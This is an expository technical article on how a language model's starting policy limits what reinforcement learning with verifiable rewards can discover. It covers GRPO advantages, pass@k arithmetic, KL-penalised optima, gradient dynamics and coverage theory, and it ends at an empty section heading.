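# How the starting policy limits what reinforcement learning discovers

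## How learning depends on what the policy tries

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives each possible action or response a probability. The policy produces an attempt, a reward function scores it, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and it is rarely untrained when reinforcement learning begins. A language model has already learned to predict large amounts of text through pretraining, and a robot controller or game engine has often learned to reproduce recorded behaviour through imitation learning. The policy at the start of reinforcement learning is called the starting policy or, for a language model, usually the base model.

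The starting policy matters because a response that is never tried gets no score, so the update cannot single it out. Researchers disagree about how much this limits learning in practice. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ask whether reward training expands what a base language model can do or reinforces patterns it already has. Much of the disagreement is about how unlikely some very rare responses are.

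### The training loop

When a language model learns to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each final answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In each round, the current policy generates several complete solutions, or rollouts, for each problem in a batch. The program scores them, and the update adjusts the policy's parameters. The next round samples from the adjusted policy. This is called on-policy learning because the attempts come from the policy being trained.

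The policy gradient is the direction in which the update moves the parameters. For each attempt, work out which small change in the parameters would make that attempt more probable, multiply the change by how far the attempt's reward exceeded some baseline, and average over attempts. In symbols, for a problem $x$ and an attempt $y$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

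Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $J$ is its expected reward, $r$ is the reward and $b$ the baseline. The simplest algorithm built on this formula is REINFORCE, which *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) traces to a 1992 paper by Williams. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a baseline leaves the average update direction unchanged and usually makes the estimate less noisy.

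The gradient depends on the policy's own behaviour because, as the subscript shows, the expectation is over responses drawn from the policy. Written out as a sum, the gradient has one term for every possible response, and each term includes the factor $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If the policy gives a flawless solution a probability of one in a million, that solution's term in the exact gradient has a weight of one in a million. In practice, the training program estimates the gradient from a handful of sampled attempts, which almost certainly don't include the flawless solution. Supervised training avoids this problem because somebody supplies the good response, and the update raises its probability however low it was.

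### Comparing attempts in a group

Most of the language-model work discussed here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a relative of it. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, dropped the second network and used the other attempts at the same question instead. The policy writes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets an advantage:

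$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The advantage replaces $r - b$ in the policy gradient. When only the final result is rewarded, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. With four successes and four failures, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation thus favours the lone success, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a proposal to remove the division would give less weight to questions with only a few correct answers.

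If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward gradient. The same happens when all eight succeed, though that matters less. GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the trained policy for diverging from a reference policy. This term remains, but *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) shows that an update from the KL term alone does not favor any attempt over the others.

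Groups in which every attempt fails are common. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on 256 problems per round with eight attempts at each. The share of problems on which all eight attempts failed peaked near 95% during roughly the first pass through the data and was still around 20% late in training. Some of the early failures may have been correct answers in the wrong format, since a checker of this kind looks for the answer in a particular place. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the same model scored higher on all their benchmarks once they accepted a correct answer in any boxed expression. "Success probability" throughout means the probability of passing the checker.

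*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every sampled attempt failed and relative performance. This is limited evidence of causation, because a weaker model fails every attempt on more problems, whatever made it weak.

The zero advantage comes from normalising rewards within the group, and other forms of reinforcement learning avoid it. If each failure scores −1 and the group mean is not subtracted, a group of eight failures lowers the probability of all eight responses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on such groups and saw pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts) rise above the base model's on two benchmarks. But this signal is a poor guide to the right answer. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so lowering one response's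 score spreads the freed probability over all the others in proportion to what they already had. A likely wrong answer therefore gains far more than an unlikely right one. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists further workarounds: resampling groups with equal rewards, predicting which prompts will produce them and skipping those, or using the policy's own uncertainty to build non-zero advantages. Skipping a prompt saves computation, but the policy then gets no direct practice on it.

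Larger groups do not entirely remove the difficulty either. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on the expected gradient, the one an unlimited number of samples would give. For one input, its size is at most the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3, times a factor that depends on the network and the response length. For a 0-or-1 reward with success probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the reward part of the bound is about 0.63 at $p = 1/2$, 0.1 at $p = 0.001$ and 0.01 at one in a million. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds, in a simplified analysis of GRPO, that a group's gradient is largest when half the attempts succeed.

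Razin and colleagues also looked for the effect in training. In three of their seven text-generation datasets, many inputs had a poor average reward under the pretrained model and almost no variation in reward between outputs. Reinforcement learning did little for those inputs. On some datasets, a short round of supervised training on 1% of the inputs let later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. The models, GPT-2 and T5-base, were small and are now old. Still, a small change to the starting policy let reinforcement learning achieve a good deal more with the same reward.

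### Pass@k and the arithmetic of rare successes

The standard measure of what a policy can reach by repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For one problem with success probability $p$, and independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its problems. Nobody observes $p$ directly, so evaluators draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ successes, and estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in general use, for $n \ge k$:

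$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples, out of the $n$ drawn, that contain no success. Putting the observed rate $c/n$ into the first formula instead gives answers that are too low on average. For example, if $p = 1/2$ and $n = k = 2$, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Two samples contain zero, one or two successes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Using $c/n$ gives estimates of 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for an average of 0.625. The estimator of Chen, Tworek and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.75. They drew 200 samples per problem to reduce noise. Their code-writing model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

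Three values of $p$ show how quickly the situation changes:

| Success probability p | Chance that 8 attempts include a success | Average attempts until the first success | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 66% | 8 | practically 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,000 | 23% |
| one in a million | 0.0008% | 1,000,000 | 0.026% |

At $p = 1/8$, about two groups in three contain a success to reinforce, so learning starts immediately. At $p = 0.001$, only about one group in 125 does. An evaluation that draws 256 samples will still record this problem as solvable nearly a quarter of the time, so a problem can look reachable in evaluation even though training rarely has a success to reinforce. At $p = 10^{-6}$, the average wait for a group with a success is about 125,000 groups.

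In the training run of Li and colleagues, one pass through the data took about 70 rounds, so 1,000 rounds give each problem about 114 attempts. If a problem's $p$ stayed at 0.001 throughout, the chance of even one success on it would be about 11%. If $p$ stayed at one in a million, the chance would be about one in 9,000.

A small sample can make a problem look easier or harder than it is. A problem with one success in eight attempts has an observed rate of 1/8, but its true $p$ may be much lower. The problem in the middle row of the table occasionally produces a success in eight attempts, yet its pass@256 is only 23%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that any problem able to produce a success in eight attempts is effectively solved at $k = 256$. They base this on putting 1/8 into the formula, which gives a pass@256 about $10^{-15}$ short of 1. They are more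 careful about groups with no successes. They calculate that a problem with a pass@256 of 99% will still fail all eight training attempts 87% of the time, so an all-failure group is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach.

Even thousands of failures do not prove that $p$ is zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is about 0.00037, or one in 2,700.

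### Three claims about the starting policy

Discussions of this subject tend to slide between three claims that differ a good deal in strength. I​t helps to give them names.

The support claim is that the trained policy can never leave the support of the starting policy, meaning the set of responses the starting policy can produce. Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing for a language model. Softmax gives every finite text a positive probability, as Wu and colleagues point out, so every correct solution is in the support from the start. A response has zero probability only when something outside the network excludes it, such as a sampling rule that cuts off unlikely words or a program that forbids certain moves. The claim has content only if support is limited to responses above some probability threshold, say one in 10,000. But training can lift a response from below any such threshold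 to above it, so "never" is wrong in principle, and only measurement can show whether this happens often.

Another claim is that the policy can find good responses, but only with more attempts than any realistic budget allows. The table is relevant here because a first success takes about $1/p$ attempts, where $p$ is the probability that one attempt succeeds. Theorists study this problem in terms of coverage, the probability that the starting policy gives to good responses. A fixed budget can go further on hard problems if it is redistributed: Li and colleagues moved attempts from easy problems to hard ones, up to 93 on a single problem, without raising the total. More importantly, $p$ can rise during training. All problems share one set of parameters, so success on easy problems can raise the success probability on hard ones that have never yielded a reward. This may partly explain why the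 share of problems on which every attempt failed fell from 95% to around 20% in their run, though their results don't isolate this effect from better formatting or from lucky successes on the hard problems themselves.

The selection claim is that the starting policy determines which of several equally rewarded behaviours becomes dominant. Suppose two methods solve a problem equally well, and the policy uses method A in 10% of attempts and method B in 0.1%. In the idealised solution with a KL penalty, reward multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so A keeps its hundredfold lead. Plain policy gradient widens that lead. For a softmax over a fixed list of responses, the gradient for each response's score is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. This is about 0.09 for A and 0.0009 for B, so A's score rises a hundred times as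 much and its lead is larger in the next round. The selection claim doesn't require success to be rare, so it can hold where the cost claim doesn't apply.

No finite number of samples can establish the support claim in its literal form, because sampling can't show that a probability is zero. Comparing pass@k between a base model and its trained descendant mainly measures how many samples each needs to find a solution. If the base model catches up at $k = 1{,}000$, it could already find the solutions in about that many samples. If the trained model regularly solves problems on which the base model failed thousands of times, training has found a way to reach those solutions with fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the base model would take. Pass@k provides almost no evidence about selection, because it counts a success by method A the same as a success by method B. A test of the selection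 claim has to hold the reward fixed, vary the starting policy, and observe which behaviour takes over.

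## Theory: how reward reweights a starting policy

The selection claim is that the starting policy determines which of several equally rewarded behaviours prevails. Theorists can analyse this exactly in the tabular case, where the policy has a short list of possible answers and a separate adjustable score for each. This case is far simpler than a language model, but it separates the effect of the reward from the effects of the update rule and of sampling.

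### The optimum with a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. To find the best policy, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) does in a short proof, define a new distribution

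$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the optimum is $\pi^*$, the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

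Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the weight of the evidence from the reward, and the optimum is the posterior. This reading usefully separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. Training can fail to reach a well-chosen target, and the network may not be able to represent that target exactly.

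With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the probability of every correct answer is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ before normalization. The odds of success therefore rise by that factor, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct answers does not change. Suppose the starting policy gives correct answer A a probability of 0.02, correct answer B 0.002, and wrong answers 0.978 in total. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,026. The weights become 440.5, 44.1 and 0.978, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.907, 0.091 and 0.002. The policy almost always succeeds, and A is still ten times as likely as B.

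A small enough $\beta$ can make a very unlikely success common. If the starting policy succeeds one time in a million, the optimal policy succeeds about 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the starting policy conditioned on success, which is the distribution obtained by sampling from the starting policy and discarding every failure. The formula thus supports the selection claim, but it doesn't explain why rare successes should stay out of reach, so that explanation has to come from the training process.

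### Dropping the penalty

Many recent training runs leave out the penalty, so there is no longer a single best policy. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy with all its probability on correct answers gets the maximum expected reward, whether it always gives the same one or spreads its probability evenly among correct answers. Which of these policies training reaches depends on the update rule.

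The plain softmax gradient moves each answer's score at the rate described earlier, $\pi(a)(r(a) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derive this form and study its behaviour. If $P$ is the total probability of success, then for two correct answers

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \big(\pi(A)-\pi(B)\big)(1-P).$$

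This is positive whenever A is ahead, so the gap widens, though ever more slowly as failures run out.

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, instead of by how much its parameters change. For a table of answers it has a simple form:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}$$

with step size $\eta$. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies this with multiplicative weights, a classical online-learning rule. Equal rewards mean equal factors, so the ratio between A and B never changes. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that each step also solves a KL-penalised problem in which the penalty applies to distance from the current policy. With fixed rewards the factors simply multiply, so $T$ natural-gradient steps without any penalty land exactly on the KL-penalised optimum for $\beta =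 1/(\eta T)$. And because the factors are positive and finite, no probability can move to or from zero. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) states this as a property of every finite step size, and it is the support claim in its literal form.

The two rules lead to very different policies in the worked example. The last row below treats the wrong answers as a single option and assumes exact gradients and small steps.

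| | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.978 | 10 |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.907 | 0.091 | 0.002 | 10 |
| Natural gradient, at 99% success | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 10 |
| Plain softmax gradient, at 99% success | 0.988 | 0.0017 | 0.010 | about 595 |

Under the plain gradient, B's probability rises at first, reaching about 0.008 when half of all attempts succeed. Probability then shifts back to A, and B ends slightly less likely than it began.

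GRPO behaves more like the plain gradient. Lochab and colleagues show that, if the advantage of correct answers is treated as constant, the expected log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities grows in proportion to the difference between those probabilities. They confirmed this in a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, where probability ended up on whichever was most likely at the start. When all outputs began equally likely, GRPO still collapsed onto one of them, and which one depended on chance in the early samples. So a starting preference determines the outcome only if it is strong enough to outweigh that chance variation.

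*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes two biases. First, a correct response that was likelier at the start is more likely to gain probability at all. Second, the size of its gain is proportional to its starting probability. The paper presents both as causes of diversity collapse, but only the first can change the proportions among correct answers, because a gain proportional to starting probability leaves their ratios unchanged, as in the KL-penalised optimum.

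### How long a better but rarer answer takes to win

Ties are a special case. Often the rare answer is better, and the question is how long it needs to overtake. Take a policy with two possible answers, where the rarer one has probability $p$ and earns $\Delta$ more reward. Under the natural gradient its log-odds rise by $\eta\Delta$ at every step, so it draws level after $\log\frac{1-p}{p}\,/\,(\eta\Delta)$ steps. Under the plain gradient the log-odds rise by only about $2p(1-p)\eta\Delta$ per step, which is tiny while $p$ is tiny, and the time grows roughly as $1/(2p\,\eta\Delta)$. With $\eta\Delta = 0.1$:

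| Starting probability of the better answer | Natural gradient, steps to draw level | Plain softmax gradient, steps to draw level | Average attempts until it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 66 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 69 | about 5,100 | 1,000 |
| one in a million | 138 | about 5 million | 1,000,000 |

A third answer can slow learning further. Mei, Xiao and colleagues ran the exact plain gradient on three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting with 94% of the probability on the worst. When the best answer began at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal within 100 steps. When those two starting values were swapped, the policy drifted towards the second-best answer and needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. By the formula above, the natural gradient with the same $\eta$ would put the best answer ahead after 41 steps from the swapped start,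 although a given step size is not quite equivalent under the two rules.

Mei and Osband (2026) explain the trap in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Bad answers lower the average reward below the second-best answer's reward, which gives that answer a positive advantage. Since it also has a high probability, its score climbs quickly. The best answer has a larger advantage, but its score grows slowly because its probability is low. Their method gives less weight to updates from rare, bad answers and escapes the trap much faster from the same starting policy.

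All these step counts assume the exact gradient. When learning from samples, both rules need about $1/p$ attempts before the better answer first appears. For a one-in-a-million answer, that is about a million attempts, which matters far more than the natural gradient's 138 steps. The theory of coverage gives formal lower bounds on the number of attempts needed.

Lochab and colleagues put the practical threshold near $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of attempts in a group. An answer with probability $p$ well below this threshold still appears about once in every $1/(Kp)$ groups, so recovery is slow and uncertain but possible. Lochab and colleagues call the loss of such an answer irreversible, which is too strong.

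### Does on-policy training stay close to where it started?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose in *RL's Razor* that, among the many ways to solve a new task, on-policy training favours those closest in KL divergence to the starting policy. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, on picking up a can. Some runs used reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty, and others used supervised fine-tuning on successful examples from another model. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning runs kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised runs lost a good deal of theirs.

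To study what causes forgetting, researchers built a toy task in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so many different output distributions are fully accurate. Across hundreds of runs, a curve based on KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. When the training labels came from the fully accurate distribution closest to the starting network's, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. Staying close to the starting network therefore seems to protect old skills, whether the training is supervised or uses reinforcement learning.

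Two differences from supervised training could explain why reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting policy: the policy generates its own training data, and training lowers the probability of failed attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these factors by running four methods on the chemistry task. The two on-policy methods moved less from the starting policy than the two that used fixed data, and learning from failures made little difference. The comparison is clean, but it covers only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model.

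Their theoretical argument is less secure. They prove that policy gradient with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the closest perfect policy, which would preserve A's tenfold lead in the worked example. The plain softmax gradient instead increases that lead to more than 595-fold. The two results are compatible because the proof assumes that each round fits the policy almost completely to its own successful attempts before sampling again, whereas a small gradient step does only a fraction of that fitting. The proof also requires a family of policies with a particular geometry, which they acknowledge neural networks generally lack.

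Still, the difference has little effect on KL divergence. In the direction that the theorem uses, the closest perfect policy in the example is 3.82 from the start, a policy that always gives answer A is 3.91 away, and one that always gives answer B is 6.21 away. A trained model can therefore lose almost all its variety among correct answers and still be very near the minimum divergence. The experiments are good evidence that on-policy training favors solutions that were already likely under the starting policy, but poor evidence that it preserves their relative probabilities. They also varied the training method rather than the starting model, so they test the selection claim only indirectly.

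### A mixture model of lost successes

Reward training can leave a model solving fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls this pass@k inversion and models it with a mixture. For each problem, the base model follows a correct mode with probability $w$ and a wrong mode with probability $1-w$. The KL-penalised optimum raises success for every $w$ above zero, so it can't explain the loss, which Zhou attributes to finite sampling. At $w = 0.01$, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

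He then assumes that training eventually makes the model always follow the correct mode if $w$ is above some threshold, and always the wrong one if $w$ is below it. Suppose one problem has $w = 0.3$, another has $w = 0.01$, and the threshold lies between them. Training raises the success rate to 100% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 50%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. Losing the harder problem barely lowers average pass@1 because the model rarely solved it in one attempt before training.

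Zhou tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on olympiad-level mathematics, using three random seeds. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. That fall is about as large as the spread between seeds, so the inversion is barely visible on the whole benchmark. Pass@256 fell much further, by 39 points, on problems that the base model solved in under 10% of attempts but had a fair chance of solving within 256. Zhou sorted the problems using a separate batch of base-model samples, which guards against mistaking lucky successes for real ability. When he removed the reward on problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts, and only penalised drift from the base model on them, the 39-point fall disappeared and pass@256 on the whole benchmark rose to 73.0%.

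These figures may be unreliable because the paper reports 654 lost problems in the rare-success group but only 201 among all problems, without explaining why the group's count exceeds the total. The commitment threshold is also an assumption, as Zhou acknowledges, and GRPO may not behave that way.

### What a table leaves out

A deeper difficulty with the mixture model is that a table of answers cannot produce the loss in pass@k. With a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty, a GRPO update on a table raises the scores of the correct answers in the group and lowers the scores of the wrong ones. If every attempt fails, the scores don't change, so a problem's success probability never falls. One correct answer can crowd out another, but that doesn't lower pass@k. If training makes a problem harder for the model to solve, the cause must be updates on other problems, which Zhou's own explanation relies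 on.

A neural network allows this because all its answers share parameters. For a small step on an attempt $y$ at problem $x$ with advantage $A$, the change in any other answer $y'$ to any problem $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The product of the two gradients is zero in a table whenever the problems differ, but in a network it can be positive or negative. An answer can therefore gain or lose probability without ever being sampled.

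Suppose a model works step by step in 1% of its attempts at any problem. On one hard problem, it succeeds in 1% of the attempts where it works this way and never otherwise, so its overall success rate there is one in 10,000. If reward on easy problems raises the habit to 90% on all problems, success on the hard problem rises to 0.9% before the model has received any reward on it. The share of eight-attempt groups with at least one success rises from 0.08% to about 7%, so the model can begin to learn from the hard problem directly. If the easy problems instead reward a shortcut that fails on the hard one, the shortcut replaces step-by-step work on every problem, and the model loses its rare successes on the hard one.

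Guarantees proved for tables may therefore not carry over. Mei and Osband give an exact counterexample in which their own method can settle on a suboptimal policy when different situations share parameters and pull them in opposite directions. In an image-classification test with a shared network, however, the method recovered from bad starting policies faster than the plain gradient.

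## Theory: coverage and the cost of finding rare successes

Coverage theory addresses whether a better algorithm could avoid the long wait for a rare first success. It also explains how pretraining shortens this wait and why the wait grows so steeply with response length.

### Measuring coverage

The coverage coefficient compares the policy that training aims for, $\pi^*$, with the starting policy $\pi_0$. It is the largest ratio between their probabilities over all problems and responses:

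$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

A high coefficient $C$ means poor coverage. We can read $C$ as a number of attempts, because we can imitate the target by sampling from the starting policy and discarding most of the responses. If we keep each response $y$ with probability $\pi^*(y\mid x)/(C\,\pi_0(y\mid x))$, the kept responses follow the target distribution exactly, and we keep one in $C$ on average.

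*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) takes the KL-penalised optimum as the target. With a 0-or-1 reward, the coverage coefficient can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, because the penalty limits how far the optimum can move from the starting policy. If the starting policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the coefficient is about 21,600 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the optimum succeeds only 2% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, where the optimum nearly always succeeds, it is about 998,000. As the penalty vanishes, the coefficient approaches $1/p$, the average number of attempts needed for a first success.

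Ratios of this kind are older than language models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, note that their version of the coefficient is a special case of concentrability, a quantity from the theory of offline reinforcement learning. In that setting, the learner has only a fixed set of recorded attempts, so it can learn little about good behaviour that rarely appears in them.

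Taking a maximum makes the coefficient fragile, since one hopeless problem among thousands sets its value. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a coverage profile instead. For a model $\hat\pi$ and a number of attempts $N$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of the target's responses that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the target does. Lower is better. Suppose every problem has a single correct response, and the model gives it a probability of 1/8 on 95% of problems and one in a million on the rest. The coefficient is a million, but $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is only 5%. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that this share is of the same order as the reward lost by best-of-N sampling, which draws about $N$ responses and keeps the one that scores highest.

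### Scored responses and sampled responses

Foster and colleagues distinguish between the number of responses that must be scored during reinforcement learning and the number that the model must generate. They find that coverage limits how far only the second number can be reduced.

The analysis covers linear softmax policies. Each response has a fixed list of $d$ numerical features, and the policy multiplies the response's starting probability by an exponential in a weighted sum of those features. Training adjusts only the weights. The reward is also a weighted sum of the features, up to a constant for each prompt, so a learner that has seen scores for enough sufficiently different responses can predict the score of any other. An earlier algorithm called XPO uses this to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ scored responses, however poor the coverage.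 But a learner that knows which features a good response has must still find a response with those features.

Foster and colleagues prove that finding such a text can be expensive. In their framework the learner gets responses only by sampling, either from the starting policy or from any other policy in the family. They construct a task on which every algorithm must do one of two things: request scores for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

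$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\right\}.$$

In the construction, only one response is good, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy in the family gives that response a noticeable probability only if the policy's weights point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can find the response either by guessing directions, which takes exponentially many guesses in $d$, or by drawing about $C$ responses from the starting policy.

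Their algorithm SpannerSampling keeps the number of scored responses small while drawing only as many samples as coverage makes unavoidable, up to polynomial factors. It first draws many pairs of responses from the starting policy and compares the features of the two responses in each pair. If earlier pairs already cover the difference, the algorithm discards the pair without scoring it. Otherwise it scores both responses and keeps the pair. The kept pairs form the "spanner", whose size depends on $d$ and the required accuracy and does not grow with the number of pairs drawn.

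Next, the algorithm fits a reward model to the scores. It uses this model to choose new responses, again by drawing from the starting policy and rejecting most draws. Where the spanner gives too little information about a response, the algorithm ignores the model's prediction. It then scores the chosen responses, refits the model and repeats.

The resulting policy is a rejection sampler, so every answer still takes about $C$ draws from the starting policy, even after learning has finished. For a one-in-a-million success with a weak penalty, that is about a million draws per answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this repeated sampling by producing a network that succeeds on its first attempt.

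Foster and colleagues also prove, under a standard conjecture about computational hardness, that no algorithm that explores only with linear softmax policies can be efficient in both scores and running time. This result applies to XPO. A simpler method that samples from its current policy without seeking out informative responses can need as many scores as the coverage coefficient.

Reducing the number of scores needed helps most when scores are expensive, as they are when people supply them. In RLVR, a program checks a final answer much faster than a model writes the solution, so sampling takes most of the time. The theory offers no general way to avoid the many samples that poor coverage requires. The section on interventions covers how practitioners try to widen exploration anyway.

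### How pretraining builds coverage

If coverage determines what reinforcement learning can find with a practical amount of sampling, it matters whether pretraining produces good coverage. Pretraining is usually measured by cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving low probability to the text that comes next. Minimising cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence from the data distribution $\pi_D$ to the model $\hat\pi$, which is the average of the log-ratio $\log(\pi_D/\hat\pi)$. The coverage profile describes how often this log-ratio is very large.

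An average is a poor guide to such extremes when responses are long. Chen, Huang and colleagues first derive the obvious bound, $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$, which implies that limiting the reward shortfall to $\varepsilon$ would take about $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$ attempts. If the KL divergence is only 0.01 per token, it totals 20 over a 2,000-token response, and limiting the shortfall to 10% would take about $10^{87}$ attempts. In practice, repeated sampling needs far fewer.

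The paper's main theorem helps explain why. Next-token prediction fits a model by maximum likelihood. Each training example to which the data distribution assigns at least $N$ times the model's probability lowers the model's total log-likelihood, relative to the true distribution, by at least $\log N$. If this happens on 5% of 1,000 examples at $N = 1{,}000$, the loss is about 345. But the fitted model's log-likelihood on the training data must be at least as high as the true distribution's, so the model would have to make up the loss by fitting accidents of the sample. The flexibility of the model class limits how much it can make up this way. For the simplest class in the paper, the resulting bound on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, with almost no dependence on response length. For the same kind of model, KL divergence can grow in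 proportion to length.

Training on a graph-reasoning task showed the same pattern. At convergence, KL divergence rose linearly with response length, but coverage did not. During training, KL kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large $N$ coverage predicted pass@N better than KL did. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore pick a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Chen, Huang and colleagues propose choosing by a tournament instead. It compares each checkpoint with every other one, counts the examples to which the other gives at least $N$ times as much probability, and selects the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. On the graph task, the tournament chose better checkpoints for pass@N than selecting by KL did.

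The theorem concerns coverage of the training data, so it gives no guarantee for a task unless the data already contain good responses to it. If responses drawn from the data distribution are correct 10% of the time, a model that covers the data well will also answer correctly within a modest number of attempts. The theorem also assumes that the model class can represent the data distribution exactly and that pretraining and later training use the same distribution of prompts. Coverage is proved necessary for best-of-N sampling, but Chen, Huang and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear.

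### Sharpening without an outside reward

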